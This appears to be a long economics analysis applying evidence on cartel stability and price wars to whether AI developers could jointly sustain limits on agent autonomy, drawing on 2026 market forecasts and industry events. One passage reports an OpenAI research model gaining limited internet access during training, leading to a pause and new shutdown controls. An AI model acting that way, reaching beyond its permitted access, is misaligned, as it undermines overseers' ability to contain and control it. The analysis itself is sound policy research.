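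In the 1880s, a cartel of railroads carried grain from Chicago to New York. Its main competitors were ships on the Great Lakes, which stopped running when the lakes froze. Robert Porter had estimated how far the cartel broke down at different times, and Rotemberg and Saloner compared his index with measures of demand.

| Year | Index of cartel breakdown | Wheat carried by rail (million bushels) | Days lakes were closed, April to December | US grain production (1880 = 100) |
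|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 0.00 | 4.13 | 35 | 100 |
| 1881 | 0.44 | 7.68 | 69 | 76 |
| 1882 | 0.21 | 2.39 | 35 | 100 |
| 1883 | 0.00 | 2.59 | 58 | 97 |
| 1884 | 0.40 | 5.90 | 58 | 110 |
| 1885 | 0.67 | 5.12 | 61 | 111 |
| 1886 | 0.06 | 2.21 | 50 | 105 |

The railroads carried the most wheat in 1881, 1884 and 1885, the three years with the worst price wars. Low rail prices could have caused the heavier traffic. The last two columns are more informative because the cartel controlled neither the ice nor the harvest. The lakes stayed closed longest in 1881 and 1885. They were closed for 58 days in both 1883 and 1884, but a price war broke out only in 1884. Rotemberg and Saloner attribute the difference to the 12% smaller harvest of 1883.

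The data give little support to the harvest part of the argument. The smallest harvest by far was in 1881, a year of price war. Over the seven years, the breakdown index has a correlation of about 0.58 with the days of closure but only 0.08 with grain production, though seven observations are too few to settle much.

Two of these price wars began around January, months before anyone knew when the lakes would reopen. Rotemberg and Saloner suspect that people could make a good guess in midwinter from the thickness of the ice. A railroad that expected a price war in the spring had little to lose by cutting its prices at once, and customers who could store grain would wait for the lower price. Developers would likewise abandon an all-or-nothing autonomy limit early if they expected to suspend it later.

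### Two theories, one cartel

Porter's 1983 study tested the theory he developed with Edward Green, in which price wars follow slumps. It used weekly data and separated collusive periods from competitive ones. According to Rotemberg and Saloner, its results did not support the idea that low demand triggered the breakdowns in collusion.

In 1994, Glenn Ellison looked for evidence of both theories in the same cartel. Rojas reports that Ellison found better support for Green and Porter's. Rojas also thinks that the data are too limited for a direct test, and that most work on the cartel has tried only to show that prices switched between a high and a low level.

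Both theories could be partly right about this cartel. Every railroad could see the ice, which made some changes in demand common knowledge, but a railroad that lost traffic in an ordinary week couldn't be sure why.

### Other reasons for low prices at a peak

Some goods get cheaper when demand for them peaks. Rojas cites soft drinks in summer and turkey at Thanksgiving. Judith Chevalier, Anil Kashyap and Peter Rossi examined this pattern in 2003 using checkout data from a Chicago supermarket chain.

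If supermarkets were colluding as in Rotemberg and Saloner's model, they would cut prices when total spending was high, because a rival's customers would then be most worth winning. The three economists found that the shop's margin on a product fell when demand for that product peaked, even if total spending was no higher than usual. They preferred a simpler explanation, the loss leader. A shop that can advertise only a few prices discounts goods that many people are about to buy, hoping that they will buy other things once inside.

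Limited capacity offers another explanation. Wilson (1998), in *Unilateral Market Power as a Catalyst for Countercyclical Markups*, describes sellers who have no agreement and can't serve the whole market. When demand falls, such a seller may do better by keeping its price up than by matching the new competitive price, so margins can be higher in slumps than in booms without collusion. Laboratory markets behaved this way when sellers had complete information about the market. Sellers with only private information tended to keep pricing the way they were used to.

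Both explanations weaken the case from cement, an industry with large plants and fixed capacity. They also suggest caution in interpreting what AI developers do. If several developers relaxed their approval rules during a busy month, each might be trying to attract new customers, even if they had never shared a limit.

### A surge in the laboratory

An experimenter can remove most of these doubts by choosing the demand and the payoffs. Rojas recruited 288 students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and paired each with one anonymous partner for all 33 rounds. In each round, each player chose either a low output, which was the cooperative choice, or a high one. Demand had a 60% chance of being medium and a 20% chance each of being high or low. Before starting, players could send their partner one message from a fixed menu of promises and threats, so the cooperation wasn't entirely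 tacit.

The experiment had three treatments:

- Under full information, players knew the level of demand before they chose, and could work out afterwards what their partner had done. These are Rotemberg and Saloner's assumptions.
- Under monitoring, they learned the level of demand only after choosing, but could still work out their partner's choice.
- Under imperfect monitoring, they never learned the level of demand. A poor result could mean weak demand or a partner who had cheated, as in Green and Porter's theory.

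Rojas also used two sets of payoffs. In the first set, when demand was high, each player earned 26 if both cooperated and 12.5 if both cheated, while a player who cheated alone earned 43. Cheating alone therefore gained 17, but it led to an average loss of 5.32 in each later round, worth 15.96 in total at the discount factor of 0.75 that Rojas intended. Because the gain slightly exceeded the loss, cooperation should fail at high demand, though not at medium or low demand. In the second set, cheating at high demand gained only 12 and led to later losses worth 21.9, so players could sustain cooperation at every level of demand.

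The table gives the share of rounds in which both players cooperated.

| Treatment and demand | First payoffs: cheating pays at high demand | Second payoffs: cheating never pays |
|---|---|---|
| Full information, high demand | 42% | 65% |
| Full information, medium demand | 52% | 70% |
| Full information, low demand | 58% | 76% |
| Full information, all rounds | 51% | 71% |
| Monitoring, all rounds | 59% | 71% |
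| Imperfect monitoring, all rounds | 31% | 41% |

With the first payoffs, cooperation was ten percentage points lower at high demand than at medium demand. With the second, it was five points lower. The larger drop therefore came with the payoffs for which the theory predicts one. But the theory also predicts no cooperation at high demand with those payoffs, and players cooperated 42% of the time. A forecast that pairs would compete at high demand and cooperate otherwise was right in 54% of rounds, compared with 51% for a forecast that they would always cooperate. Rojas counts this as support for Rotemberg and Saloner, though not overwhelming.

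The design raises a further difficulty because the first 30 rounds were certain to take place and the computer could end the game only after that. Rojas also gives the chance that it would do so as 25% in one passage and 20% in another. At 20%, the later loss would be 21.3 instead of 15.96, and cooperation at high demand would be sustainable after all.

The guaranteed rounds matter even more. In round 25, players still had five certain rounds to come. Cheating then would have gained them 17 and lost them about 21 later, even if they expected to compete in every later high-demand round. Five of the six high-demand rounds came in round 25 or earlier, so by this calculation players had enough to lose in nearly all of them, yet cooperation still fell. Players seem to have responded more to the large immediate gain than to a careful sum of later losses. If developers did the same, a surge could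 endanger an autonomy limit even with the future-to-present ratio, F, comfortably above T.

### What players could see

Monitoring had a much larger effect than any other change Rojas made to the information players had. With the first payoffs, both players cooperated in 59% of rounds when they could work out what their partner had done, and in 31% when they couldn't. With the second payoffs, the figures were 71% and 41%. These results support the emphasis on outside evaluators and visible settings for an autonomy limit.

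Knowing demand in advance didn't help players cooperate, and under the first payoffs it lowered cooperation by eight points. Rojas regards this as contrary to conventional wisdom, but it follows from Rotemberg and Saloner's reasoning. A player who doesn't know that a surge is coming can't save cheating for it. The expected gain from cheating was 6.68 when demand was unknown, compared with 17 when a player knew it was high. Developers could perhaps create a similar effect by committing to announce any change in their agents' permissions well in advance. A developer could still break the limit, but would find it harder to time the break for a surge in demand.

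### Do breakdowns heal?

Price wars are temporary in both Rotemberg and Saloner's theory and Green and Porter's. In Rojas's full-information treatment, average cooperation did recover soon after each round of high demand, but some pairs never went back to cooperating.

Rojas compared several rules of behaviour with the players' actual choices. The single rule that matched the choices best was permanent punishment, in which players cooperate until someone cheats and then never cooperate again. Rotemberg and Saloner's rule of competing only when demand is high came second. Punishments lasting one to six rounds did worse, and single-round punishment explained the choices no better than chance. The best match overall was a mixture in which players responded both to demand and to what their partner had just done.

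This is discouraging for an all-or-nothing autonomy limit, which developers would have to restore after each surge. Some of Rojas's pairs apparently couldn't recover in this way, although they had exchanged messages at the start and each player had only one partner. In a fast-moving market, four companies would have to restore the limit together.

The evidence for Green and Porter's pattern is less clear. Under imperfect monitoring, cooperation fell after low demand in four of six cases with the first payoffs and in five of six with the second. Permanent breakdown again described the data better than a temporary price war. Both players cooperated in 73% of rounds before low demand first occurred, compared with 33% afterwards under the first payoffs and 43% under the second. This contrast probably overstates the effect of low demand, which first occurred in round 2. The comparison is therefore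 largely between the opening rounds and all later ones, and cooperation declined over time in all the treatments.

### Looking ahead to demand

Haltiwanger and Harrington's theory makes a more specific prediction than Rotemberg and Saloner's. If two periods have the same demand, margins should be higher in the one before demand rises. Retail gasoline is a good market for testing this because demand is seasonal and stations can forecast it.

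Severin Borenstein and Andrea Shepard ran such a test on American cities in 1996. For a given level of current demand and cost, retail margins were higher when demand was likely to rise the following month, and lower when wholesale prices were likely to rise, which would reduce the future profit at stake. The second result is valuable because it doesn't involve demand. It suggests that sellers respond to the future profit they could lose, which is what F measures.

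Rosenbaum and Yang, in *The Effects Of The Business Cycle On Oligopoly Coordination*, tested the same prediction on the American aluminium industry, allowing the effects of past demand to persist in various ways. Prices and margins again rose with expected future demand. This evidence is less convincing than the gasoline result, however, because aluminium can be stored. Anyone who expects strong demand next year has a reason to hold metal back today, which raises the current price even in a competitive market. Nobody can store an agent's work, so the gasoline result is the closer guide.

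Khan and Strathearn's version of the theory predicts more cartels in expansions than in contractions, and therefore more for the authorities to find. To test this, they used the US Justice Department's antitrust cases about collusion from 1970 to 2016, which averaged 6.4 a quarter. They measured the business cycle mainly by corporate profit after tax as a share of national output.

The department filed 4.7 collusion cases a quarter when that share was between 3% and 6%, 5.9 when it was between 6% and 9%, and 11.0 when it was above 9%. In a regression without controls, a rise of one percentage point in the share was associated with about 19% more filings. After Khan and Strathearn controlled for the antitrust division's budget and a 1993 leniency programme for firms that confessed, the increase fell to about 6% and was significant only at the 10% level.

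Most of the original relationship therefore reflected the leniency programme, which roughly tripled filings and came into force before a period of high profits. The remaining relationship is hard to interpret, because the date of a court case is a poor guide to when the firms colluded. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a survey of many studies, finds that cartels last about five years on average, so a case filed in a boom may concern an agreement from before the last recession. Firms may also be more willing to confess after their cartel has collapsed. More filings could then indicate more breakdowns, the opposite of what Khan and Strathearn infer.

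Studies of when cartels formed and ended have mixed results. Khan and Strathearn report that García Galindo and colleagues found in 2017 that expansions brought both more new cartels and more break-ups in European Union cases. Hyytinen and colleagues studied Finnish manufacturing from 1951 to 1990 and found that firms were more likely both to form a cartel and to continue one after good news about national output. Haltiwanger and Harrington's theory fits the Finnish result and the European rise in new cartels, but not the European rise in break-ups.

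Ordinary business cycles may also matter little. In their survey article *Cartels*, Levenstein and Suslow conclude that predictable swings in demand rarely undermine an effective cartel, and that a cartel that such swings do disrupt may already have been fragile. This agrees with the arithmetic of an autonomy limit, in which a foreseeable fall breaks the limit only if F was already close to T. But Levenstein and Suslow add that unexpected shocks and rapid industry growth do undermine effective cartels.

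### Growth across industries

That conclusion about growth conflicts with the simplest theory, and the underlying studies disagree. The Webb-Pomerene Act allows American exporters to form cartels. Dick (1996), in *When Are Cartels Stable Contracts?*, found that these cartels lasted longer when demand was growing and prices were stable. They also lasted longer if they sold to small buyers and included most of the industry. Correia-da-Silva and colleagues contrast this research with a 1975 study by Peter Asch and Joseph Seneca, who concluded that slow-growing firms have more incentive to collude than fast-growing ones.

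Dick studied how long existing cartels survived, whereas Asch and Seneca studied which firms were inclined to collude. Slow growth could also be a result of collusion, because firms that keep prices high sell less.

A more general problem is that most research uses cartels that the authorities caught, or ones that were legal for some special reason. If rapid growth made collusion easier to hide, perhaps because customers with rising incomes complained less, prosecuted cartels would come mainly from slow-growing industries even if collusion was equally common everywhere. Levenstein and Suslow suspect a similar bias in research on the number of firms, since a cartel with many members or a trade association is easier to detect. Legal export cartels avoid this bias, but they cover only a very small part of the economy.

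Evidence from Britain in the 1950s avoids the problem. Price-fixing agreements were widespread and legal but unenforceable in court, which is the situation the theory describes. A 1956 law required firms to register them, and most did, because nobody yet knew how strict the new Restrictive Practices Court would be. The court struck down the first agreements in 1959, and firms abandoned nearly all the rest.

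*In Which Industries Is Collusion More Likely?* (Symeonidis, 1999) used the register and other records to classify 151 manufacturing industries. Nearly half had collusive agreements. Symeonidis later described the data as free from sample selection bias.

Collusion was more likely in industries with moderate growth than in stagnant, declining or fast-growing ones. Symeonidis suggests that fast growth may make demand harder to predict, attract new firms, or leave rivals without enough capacity to retaliate.

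These results deserve some caution. In the published version of the study, Symeonidis (2003) refers only to "some evidence" that the effect of growth changes direction. Many of the agreements dated from the world wars or the depression between them, and some from the 1880s, so conditions in the 1950s can at best explain which agreements survived, not why firms first made them. Probably no British industry of the time grew nearly as fast as the market for AI agents in 2026. If the pattern holds at all, that market is far into the range where faster growth makes agreements less likely.

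### Growing and shrinking markets in the laboratory

Fast-growing industries differ from slow-growing ones in many ways besides growth. Abbink and Brandts (2009), in *Collusion in growing and shrinking markets*, isolated the effect of growth with an experiment in which pairs of subjects competed on price. Demand grew at a constant rate for some pairs and shrank for the others, at a constant rate chosen so that both groups faced the same market sizes in opposite order.

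The experiment also made the collusive price easy to see. Customers bought a fixed quantity at any price up to a maximum, so the best price for the pair was that maximum. Confusion about where to set the price therefore can't explain why subjects failed to collude.

Theory predicts that firms can collude more easily in a growing market than in a shrinking one. Suppose one market grows by 10% a period and another shrinks by about 9.1%, the rate that would reverse that growth. Two price-setting firms need a discount factor of at least about 0.45 to collude in the growing market and 0.55 in the shrinking one. A pair with a discount factor between those values could collude only in the growing market. No discount factor would allow a pair to collude only in the shrinking market.

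Abbink and Brandts found the reverse. Collusion was significantly greater when demand shrank.

They conjecture that the prospect of rapidly declining profit discourages firms from cheating. This is psychologically plausible. Two players who know that the best rounds are happening now may not want to waste them on a price war, while players in a growing market may feel they can fight now and make peace later. The standard calculation doesn't support the conjecture, though, because the gains from cheating in a shrinking market are also largest at the start. The experiment provides stronger evidence that the two groups differed than of why they did.

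Another possible explanation is the order of the rounds. Pairs in the growing market started with little money at stake, so some may have experimented, undercut each other and got used to competing before the rounds became valuable. Pairs in the shrinking market had more at stake at the start and had to take the first rounds seriously.

Yet starting with small stakes can also help. *Starting Small* reports an experiment in which the same two players play a prisoner's dilemma twice. Players who could decide how to divide the stakes between the two rounds learned to risk less in the first and more in the second, which raised cooperation. It rose more than when the experimenter imposed the same division. By choosing to start small, players may show their partner something about their intentions, which they can't do when the division is imposed.

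Abbink and Brandts imposed demand growth on their participants, as the market does on AI developers, but developers would still control the scope of their limit. They could begin with a narrow rule, such as requiring agents to ask before deleting a customer's data, and add a cap on run time once each had seen the others comply. If *Starting Small* is a guide, expanding the limit gradually would build more restraint than market growth would.

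The most direct test of whether growth supports restraint is an experiment whose result was the opposite of what the theory predicts. It is only one experiment, with two price-setters, no entry and a complete loss of profit after collusion fails, so it should not be given too much weight. The British data do agree with the theory over part of the range. Dick's export cartels agree with it more fully, though it is unclear how well they represent other industries.

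### Do people weigh gain against loss?

Recent experiments suggest that people may not weigh gains against later losses as the theory assumes, even in conditions much simpler than a growing market.

In Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), *Facing the Grim Truth*, students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer that they knew would cooperate until they defected, then defect for good. This removed any doubt about what the other side would do and any concern for its welfare, so students only had to weigh a gain now against a loss later. Only 1–3% of them always behaved as the theory predicts, and 3–8% did so at least 95% of the time.

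If so few people solve the problem when the stakes are constant and the opponent's reaction is certain, it is less surprising that Abbink and Brandts's subjects didn't respond to growth as the theory requires. Companies have finance departments and more time to think, so they should do better than students in a laboratory. But they also face a harder problem, because to benefit from expected growth, a developer must forecast its market several years ahead and believe its rivals have reached a similar forecast.

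The number of players also affects cooperation more than the formula predicts. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) varied group size while holding the main payoffs constant, so that the lowest discount factor able to sustain cooperation stayed the same. Larger groups should in theory have had as much reason to cooperate as smaller ones, but cooperation fell as groups grew. A fifth developer could therefore make an autonomy limit harder to sustain even if T stayed the same, and growth that attracts new developers could weaken the limit more than the earlier arithmetic suggests.

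### From price cartels to limits on agents

The best-supported prediction is that restraint depends on firms being able to see what their rivals do. Experiments also support the prediction that a temporary surge in demand strains restraint, and some industrial history suggests the same. The gasoline study gives good reason to think that firms consider future profits, but the evidence that recessions break cartels is patchy. The prediction that faster growth makes restraint steadily easier has the least support, so an argument that AI developers will keep a limit because their market is about to boom would rest mainly on theory.

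All this evidence concerns agreements on prices or output, whereas a limit on agent autonomy would restrict what a product can do. The British register offers a useful comparison because its cartels could have restricted almost anything. According to Symeonidis, they typically fixed prices, discounts and conditions of sale. In all but one or two industries, each firm decided its own research spending, although some firms shared technical information or licensed patents to one another. No industry that relied heavily on advertising restricted advertising in the media.

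These British firms were free to agree to hold back product development but almost always chose not to. They may have thought a rival's research was too hard to check, or seen little profit in such an agreement. An autonomy limit is partly easier to check, since anyone can test whether a product on sale stops for approval, which makes it more like a rule about discounts than a cap on research. A limit on agents inside a developer's own laboratory is much closer to the restrictions that the British firms almost never adopted.

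Cartels elsewhere sometimes restricted more than price. Levenstein and Suslow describe negotiations that start with prices and market shares, then expand to advertising, transport costs and production capacity as members try to prevent other ways of cheating. These restrictions protect an agreement on price. An autonomy limit would have to last without one, because developers could hardly fix prices too without breaking competition law. Since they could still compete on price, the limit might bring them little extra profit to lose if it collapsed. Price cartels don't have this weakness, so their record probably overstates how well a limit on autonomy would last.

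The British record is more encouraging in one respect. Firms mostly honoured their agreements, even though most of the agreements contained no penalties and no court would enforce any of them. The firms could meet openly, write down what they had agreed and argue about doubtful cases. AI developers could do the same only if competition authorities accepted the limit as a safety measure. Otherwise they would have to rely on tacit understanding, which is harder to reach on what counts as human approval, for example, than on the price of cement.

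## What do the models say about AI agent markets in 2026?

The market for AI agents is growing much faster than most industries in which economists have looked for collusion. In the models, rapid growth can support or undermine an autonomy limit, depending on how developers expect the growth to end and how much of an early lead a developer that broke the limit could keep.

### How fast demand is growing

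Few developers publish their revenue from agents alone, but figures are available for Claude Code's early growth. According to the investment firm InterCapital, its annualised revenue passed $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026.

Later figures cover Anthropic as a whole. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. The nine-month total of $33.2 billion in *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) implies that quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from roughly 145% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. In the filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic warns investors that growth will slow further, possibly sharply.

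At the end of October, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion, up 14% in a month. To calculate this figure, Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds a year of subscriptions at the current rate. One busy month therefore raises it a great deal, and a rival could not tell from it whether growth is temporary or lasting, which determines whether high demand strains a limit.

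The most widely quoted forecasts for the whole market come from the research firm Gartner. Enterprise DNA (2026), a training company, gives Gartner's figures for spending on agent software as $206.5 billion in 2026 and $376.3 billion in 2027. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner forecasts agentic AI will overtake chatbot spending by 2027* (2026) reports slightly higher figures from the October edition, $208.0 billion and $380.7 billion. In that forecast, spending then rises by about $200 billion a year to $999.5 billion in 2030, so annual growth slows from 83% in 2027 to about 26% in 2030.

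The October forecasts cover agents embedded in business software, so much of the money goes to the companies that sell that software rather than to AI developers. Gartner counts spending on the underlying models separately. In May, Gartner (2026) expected that spending to grow by 110% in 2026 and about 81% in 2027. In November, it forecast that spending on generative models would grow by 82% in 2027 to $51 billion, which implies about $28 billion in 2026. Anthropic alone earned more than that in nine months, so either Gartner counts much of the developers' revenue elsewhere or its estimate is far too low. This mismatch matters less for the future-to-present ratio, F, because F depends on growth rates and the two forecasts for 2027 are almost the same.

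A more serious problem is that F should be calculated from profit. Anthropic's revenue rose by almost half between the second quarter and the third, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's agents use more computing power than its other products, so agent sales could grow quickly without profit keeping up.

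A published forecast also doesn't show what developers expect. Anthropic's plans for 2026 turned out to be far too low, and developers may be planning for a very different market from the one Gartner describes.

### Signs that expectations could turn

Investors became much less confident in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) lists worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10%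 for a Second Straight Month* (2026). The Nasdaq fell again on 4 December, to 24,187.

Share prices give a rough market estimate of F, calculated by dividing a company's value by its current yearly profit. If current profit stays the same and the value of future profit falls by a quarter, F also falls by a quarter. In the running example, F in a flat market would fall from 4 to 3, the lowest value at which the limit holds.

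The sell-off is weak evidence about demand for agents, though. Chip makers can lose sales because data centres are hard to finance, even if customers want as many agents as before. Share prices also fall when investors demand higher returns. On 11 November, after the worst day of the sell-off, Ehsan mentioned reports that orders for Anthropic's shares far exceeded the number on offer.

The price range Anthropic had set would value the company at $916 billion to $1.02 trillion, roughly 100 times its adjusted operating income (a measure Anthropic defines itself) at the third-quarter rate. That price makes sense if investors expect the whole market to grow enormously, or if they expect Anthropic to pull permanently ahead of its rivals. Market growth would give every developer more to lose by breaking a shared limit, while the prospect of a permanent lead would give a developer a reason to break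 it. The price alone can't show which outcome investors expect.

As early as October 2025, Gartner judged that the supply of AI agents far exceeded demand and predicted a market correction. But a year later, it expected spending on embedded agents to more than double in 2026. Enterprise DNA reports that Gartner also expects companies to cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. According to Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals*, only 17% of organisations have deployed agents, while more than 60% expect to do so within two years. If they do, much of the growth from new customers will come before 2029, and developers will then have to rely more on existing ones.

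### Gradual slowdown or foreseen bust

The table applies the recursion for F to Gartner's October forecast, using spending as a stand-in for profit and a year as the period, and keeping δ at 0.8. It assumes equal yearly increases for 2028 and 2029 and no growth after 2030. The bust is an invented alternative in which spending falls by 40% in 2028 and then stays constant, and every developer knows this in advance.

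| Year | Spending if growth slows gradually ($ billion) | F | Spending with a bust in 2028 ($ billion) | F, counting only years when the limit is kept | All-or-nothing limit with the bust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 208 | 15.1 | 208 | 3.5 | kept |
| 2027 | 381 | 9.3 | 381 | 2.4 | suspended |
| 2028 | 587 | 6.5 | 228 | 4.0 | kept |
| 2029 | 793 | 5.0 | 228 | 4.0 | kept |
| 2030 and later | 1,000 | 4.0 | 228 | 4.0 | kept |

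With a gradual slowdown, F never falls below 4. The four developers in the running example have a required ratio T of 3, so they can keep their limit throughout. In 2026 they have five times as much at stake as they need to keep it.

Developers who foresee a bust suspend the limit for one year, 2027, even though that is the busiest year. They can keep it in 2026 because the market after the bust will still be about 10% larger than in 2026. If the market were going to be more than about 6% smaller than in 2026, the limit would fail in 2026 too. Developers must also be about 85% sure that everyone will restore the limit in 2028. A graded limit does better here too, because loosening it by a fifth in 2027 would remove the temptation to break it.

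Developers would have to be very sure of the bust for this to happen. Suppose that in 2027 they expect either a 40% fall the following year or continued growth as forecast. The limit survives unless they put the chance of a fall above about 91%. The slump in share prices may have made a bust seem more likely, but it can hardly have made anyone that certain.

### A lead that lasts

The gradual path looks much less safe if a deviator can keep some of its advantage after rivals respond. In a flat market, deviation is profitable if the lasting lead is worth 1.25% of each later year's market. In 2026, on Gartner's path, the lead would have to be worth 4%, because the deviator's losses from the end of the limit also grow with the market.

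That protection is real only if such leads are harder to win later, for instance because most customers have already chosen a supplier. If a developer could still win a 2% lead in 2030, the limit would fail then. Developers would foresee this and would not keep the limit in 2026 either.

As before, growth makes breaking the limit more tempting once the lead exceeds 5% of each later market. If the market grows along Gartner's path, a developer that expected to keep a lead of 7% of each later market would gain a total equal to 45% of today's market by breaking the limit, about twice as much as in a flat market.

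Anthropic appears to think that very large leads are possible. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the company's core plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems improve their successors, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If that is right, a limit on agents inside the lab would be the hardest to sustain, because those agents do the research.

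### Which assumptions change the verdict

Whether the limit holds also depends on developers' market shares. The four developers in the running example have equal shares, but InterCapital reports that Claude handles between 42% and 54% of business coding work, against roughly 21% for OpenAI. If a deviator still takes a fifth of its rivals' profit, and every developer loses a fifth of its own once all have lifted the limit, then T is (1 − s)/s for a developer with share s. T is 1 for a leader with half the market and 9 for a developer with a tenth, because the smaller developer has many customers to win and little profit to lose. In a flat market with δ at 0.8, any developer with less than a fifth of the market would break the limit.

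The next table starts from the gradual slowdown in the running example and changes one thing at a time. In the quarterly-response column, rivals take three months to notice and match a deviation, so δ is about 0.946 per quarter.

| Change to the running example | Rivals respond in a year | Rivals respond in a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| None | holds | holds |
| The limit adds less to profit (w is 0.22) | never begins | holds |
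| One developer has a tenth of the market | never begins | holds |
| A deviator can always win a lasting lead of 2% | never begins | holds |
| Everyone foresees a 40% fall in 2028 | suspended in 2027 | holds |
| The same fall, and no developer restores the limit afterwards | never begins | never begins |
| A deviator can always win a lasting lead of 7% | never begins | never begins |
| Lifting the limit raises joint profit | never begins | never begins |

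The limit survives most of these changes if developers respond quickly to a breach, which is a reasonable assumption when the limit is a setting in a product that anyone can buy. A quick response doesn't help when one developer has a large, lasting lead or when developers have nothing to lose.

The last row is the most important to get right, and the evidence on it is mixed. If agents that run unattended sell better and cost little more to operate, a limit lowers developers' joint profit, and they can't sustain it whatever growth they forecast. Anthropic's third-quarter loss suggests that selling more agent work does not automatically bring more profit. But that quarter's results also reflect expensive short-term contracts for computing power, so they can't show what developers would earn in a market without approval rules.

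Demand for unrestricted agents may also be weaker than developers hope. Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers of business software in mid-2025. Three quarters were at least piloting some kind of agent, but only 15% were considering fully autonomous ones. If a deviator could attract at most 15% of its rivals' customers, its share would rise from 0.25 to about 0.36 instead of 0.40, and T would fall from 3 to 2.25. The survey is old for this market, but in 2026 Gartner still considered fully autonomous agents unready for most business uses.

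### Looser limits for customers, tighter ones in the laboratory

No evidence has emerged that the leading developers shared an autonomy limit in 2025 or 2026, so their conduct can show how they handled their own limits while demand grew, but not whether growth preserved a shared one.

Approval prompts became less common, most visibly when Claude Code's automated check became the default in August 2026. The longest unattended sessions had already been getting longer, at least as much because of users' requests and the models' abilities as because of any decision to loosen a rule.

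Anthropic changed its default in a quarter when revenue rose by almost half. Rotemberg and Saloner's model would explain this if developers had been keeping a common limit and thought the rise in demand was temporary. But by 2025 some browser agents were already acting with little supervision, and Anthropic was investing as if demand would last.

Other explanations fit at least as well. Anthropic had a safety reason for the change, because in its tests, the check blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. It also had a commercial reason, because customers found constant prompts tiresome. Anthropic was short of computing power at the time, so it had less to gain than usual from attracting customers, but a better product could still have helped it keep existing ones. A company with either motive would have made the same change.

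OpenAI, by contrast, restricted its models' access to outside systems during training. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that its most advanced training now runs without a live internet connection, and that a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

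OpenAI adopted these restrictions without waiting for its rivals. In the model's terms, it presumably judged that it was better off with them whatever its rivals did. A developer in that position will keep its restrictions without any threat of punishment, and a boom will not change that unless the gain from lifting them grows larger than the expected loss from an accident.

### Restraint that depends on rivals

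Some developers have made other kinds of restraint conditional. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the company's safety requirements for powerful models. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust those requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules.

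This resembles the punishment in the models, because a developer that abandons a safeguard can expect OpenAI to relax its own. But the response would be slow and mild, since OpenAI would have to gather evidence first and would then match the rival only in part. The clause also concerned safeguards on dangerous capabilities, not limits on how long an agent may run alone. And OpenAI may have wanted the clause so that it could relax its own safeguards if needed, not to deter rivals.

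Anthropic took a similar position on the speed of development in the filing for its share sale. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company whether or not other developers do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. This condition protects a developer from being the only one to slow down, but if every developer adopts it, none will slow down without a way to coordinate.

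### The September proposal to slow down

The developers' most visible attempt to coordinate, in September 2026, concerned the pace of AI development. Slowing development would delay more capable models, whereas an autonomy limit restricts the agents that already exist. A company could do either without the other. For example, it could postpone next year's model while selling this year's agents with no approval rules.

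In July, high-ranking employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Such a slowdown overlaps with an autonomy limit because automated development depends on agents that do research with little supervision.

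On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed, on the same day according to Huamani. Stan (2026) adds in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that three days after the essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

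The American government did not take up the idea. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and asked why industry leaders would want rules that could bankrupt them. He then announced an AI task force and a future "AI czar" but gave few details.

By December the clearest result was that Anthropic and OpenAI had let outside evaluators into their companies. New models kept arriving quickly. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). OpenAI's September pause did slow its work for eleven days, but the pause was a response to a containment failure.

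In the models, a limit fails when a developer finds it profitable to break an existing understanding. The September proposal seems to have stalled before the companies had agreed how much to slow down or how to verify the slowdown. It therefore provides little evidence about whether growth makes restraint easier to keep, but more about how hard restraint is to agree on.

The public replies are equally poor evidence of motives. The four leaders gave up very little by agreeing in principle, since none of them had to delay anything. A chief executive who feared a disaster would have welcomed the proposal, and so would one who hoped rivals would slow down more than his own company. The July statement is somewhat more informative, because its signatories described the pressure that the models predict and had less to gain from doing so than their employers might have.

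### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed to slow improvements to competing products, which would violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. They want an injunction and treble damages, and hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

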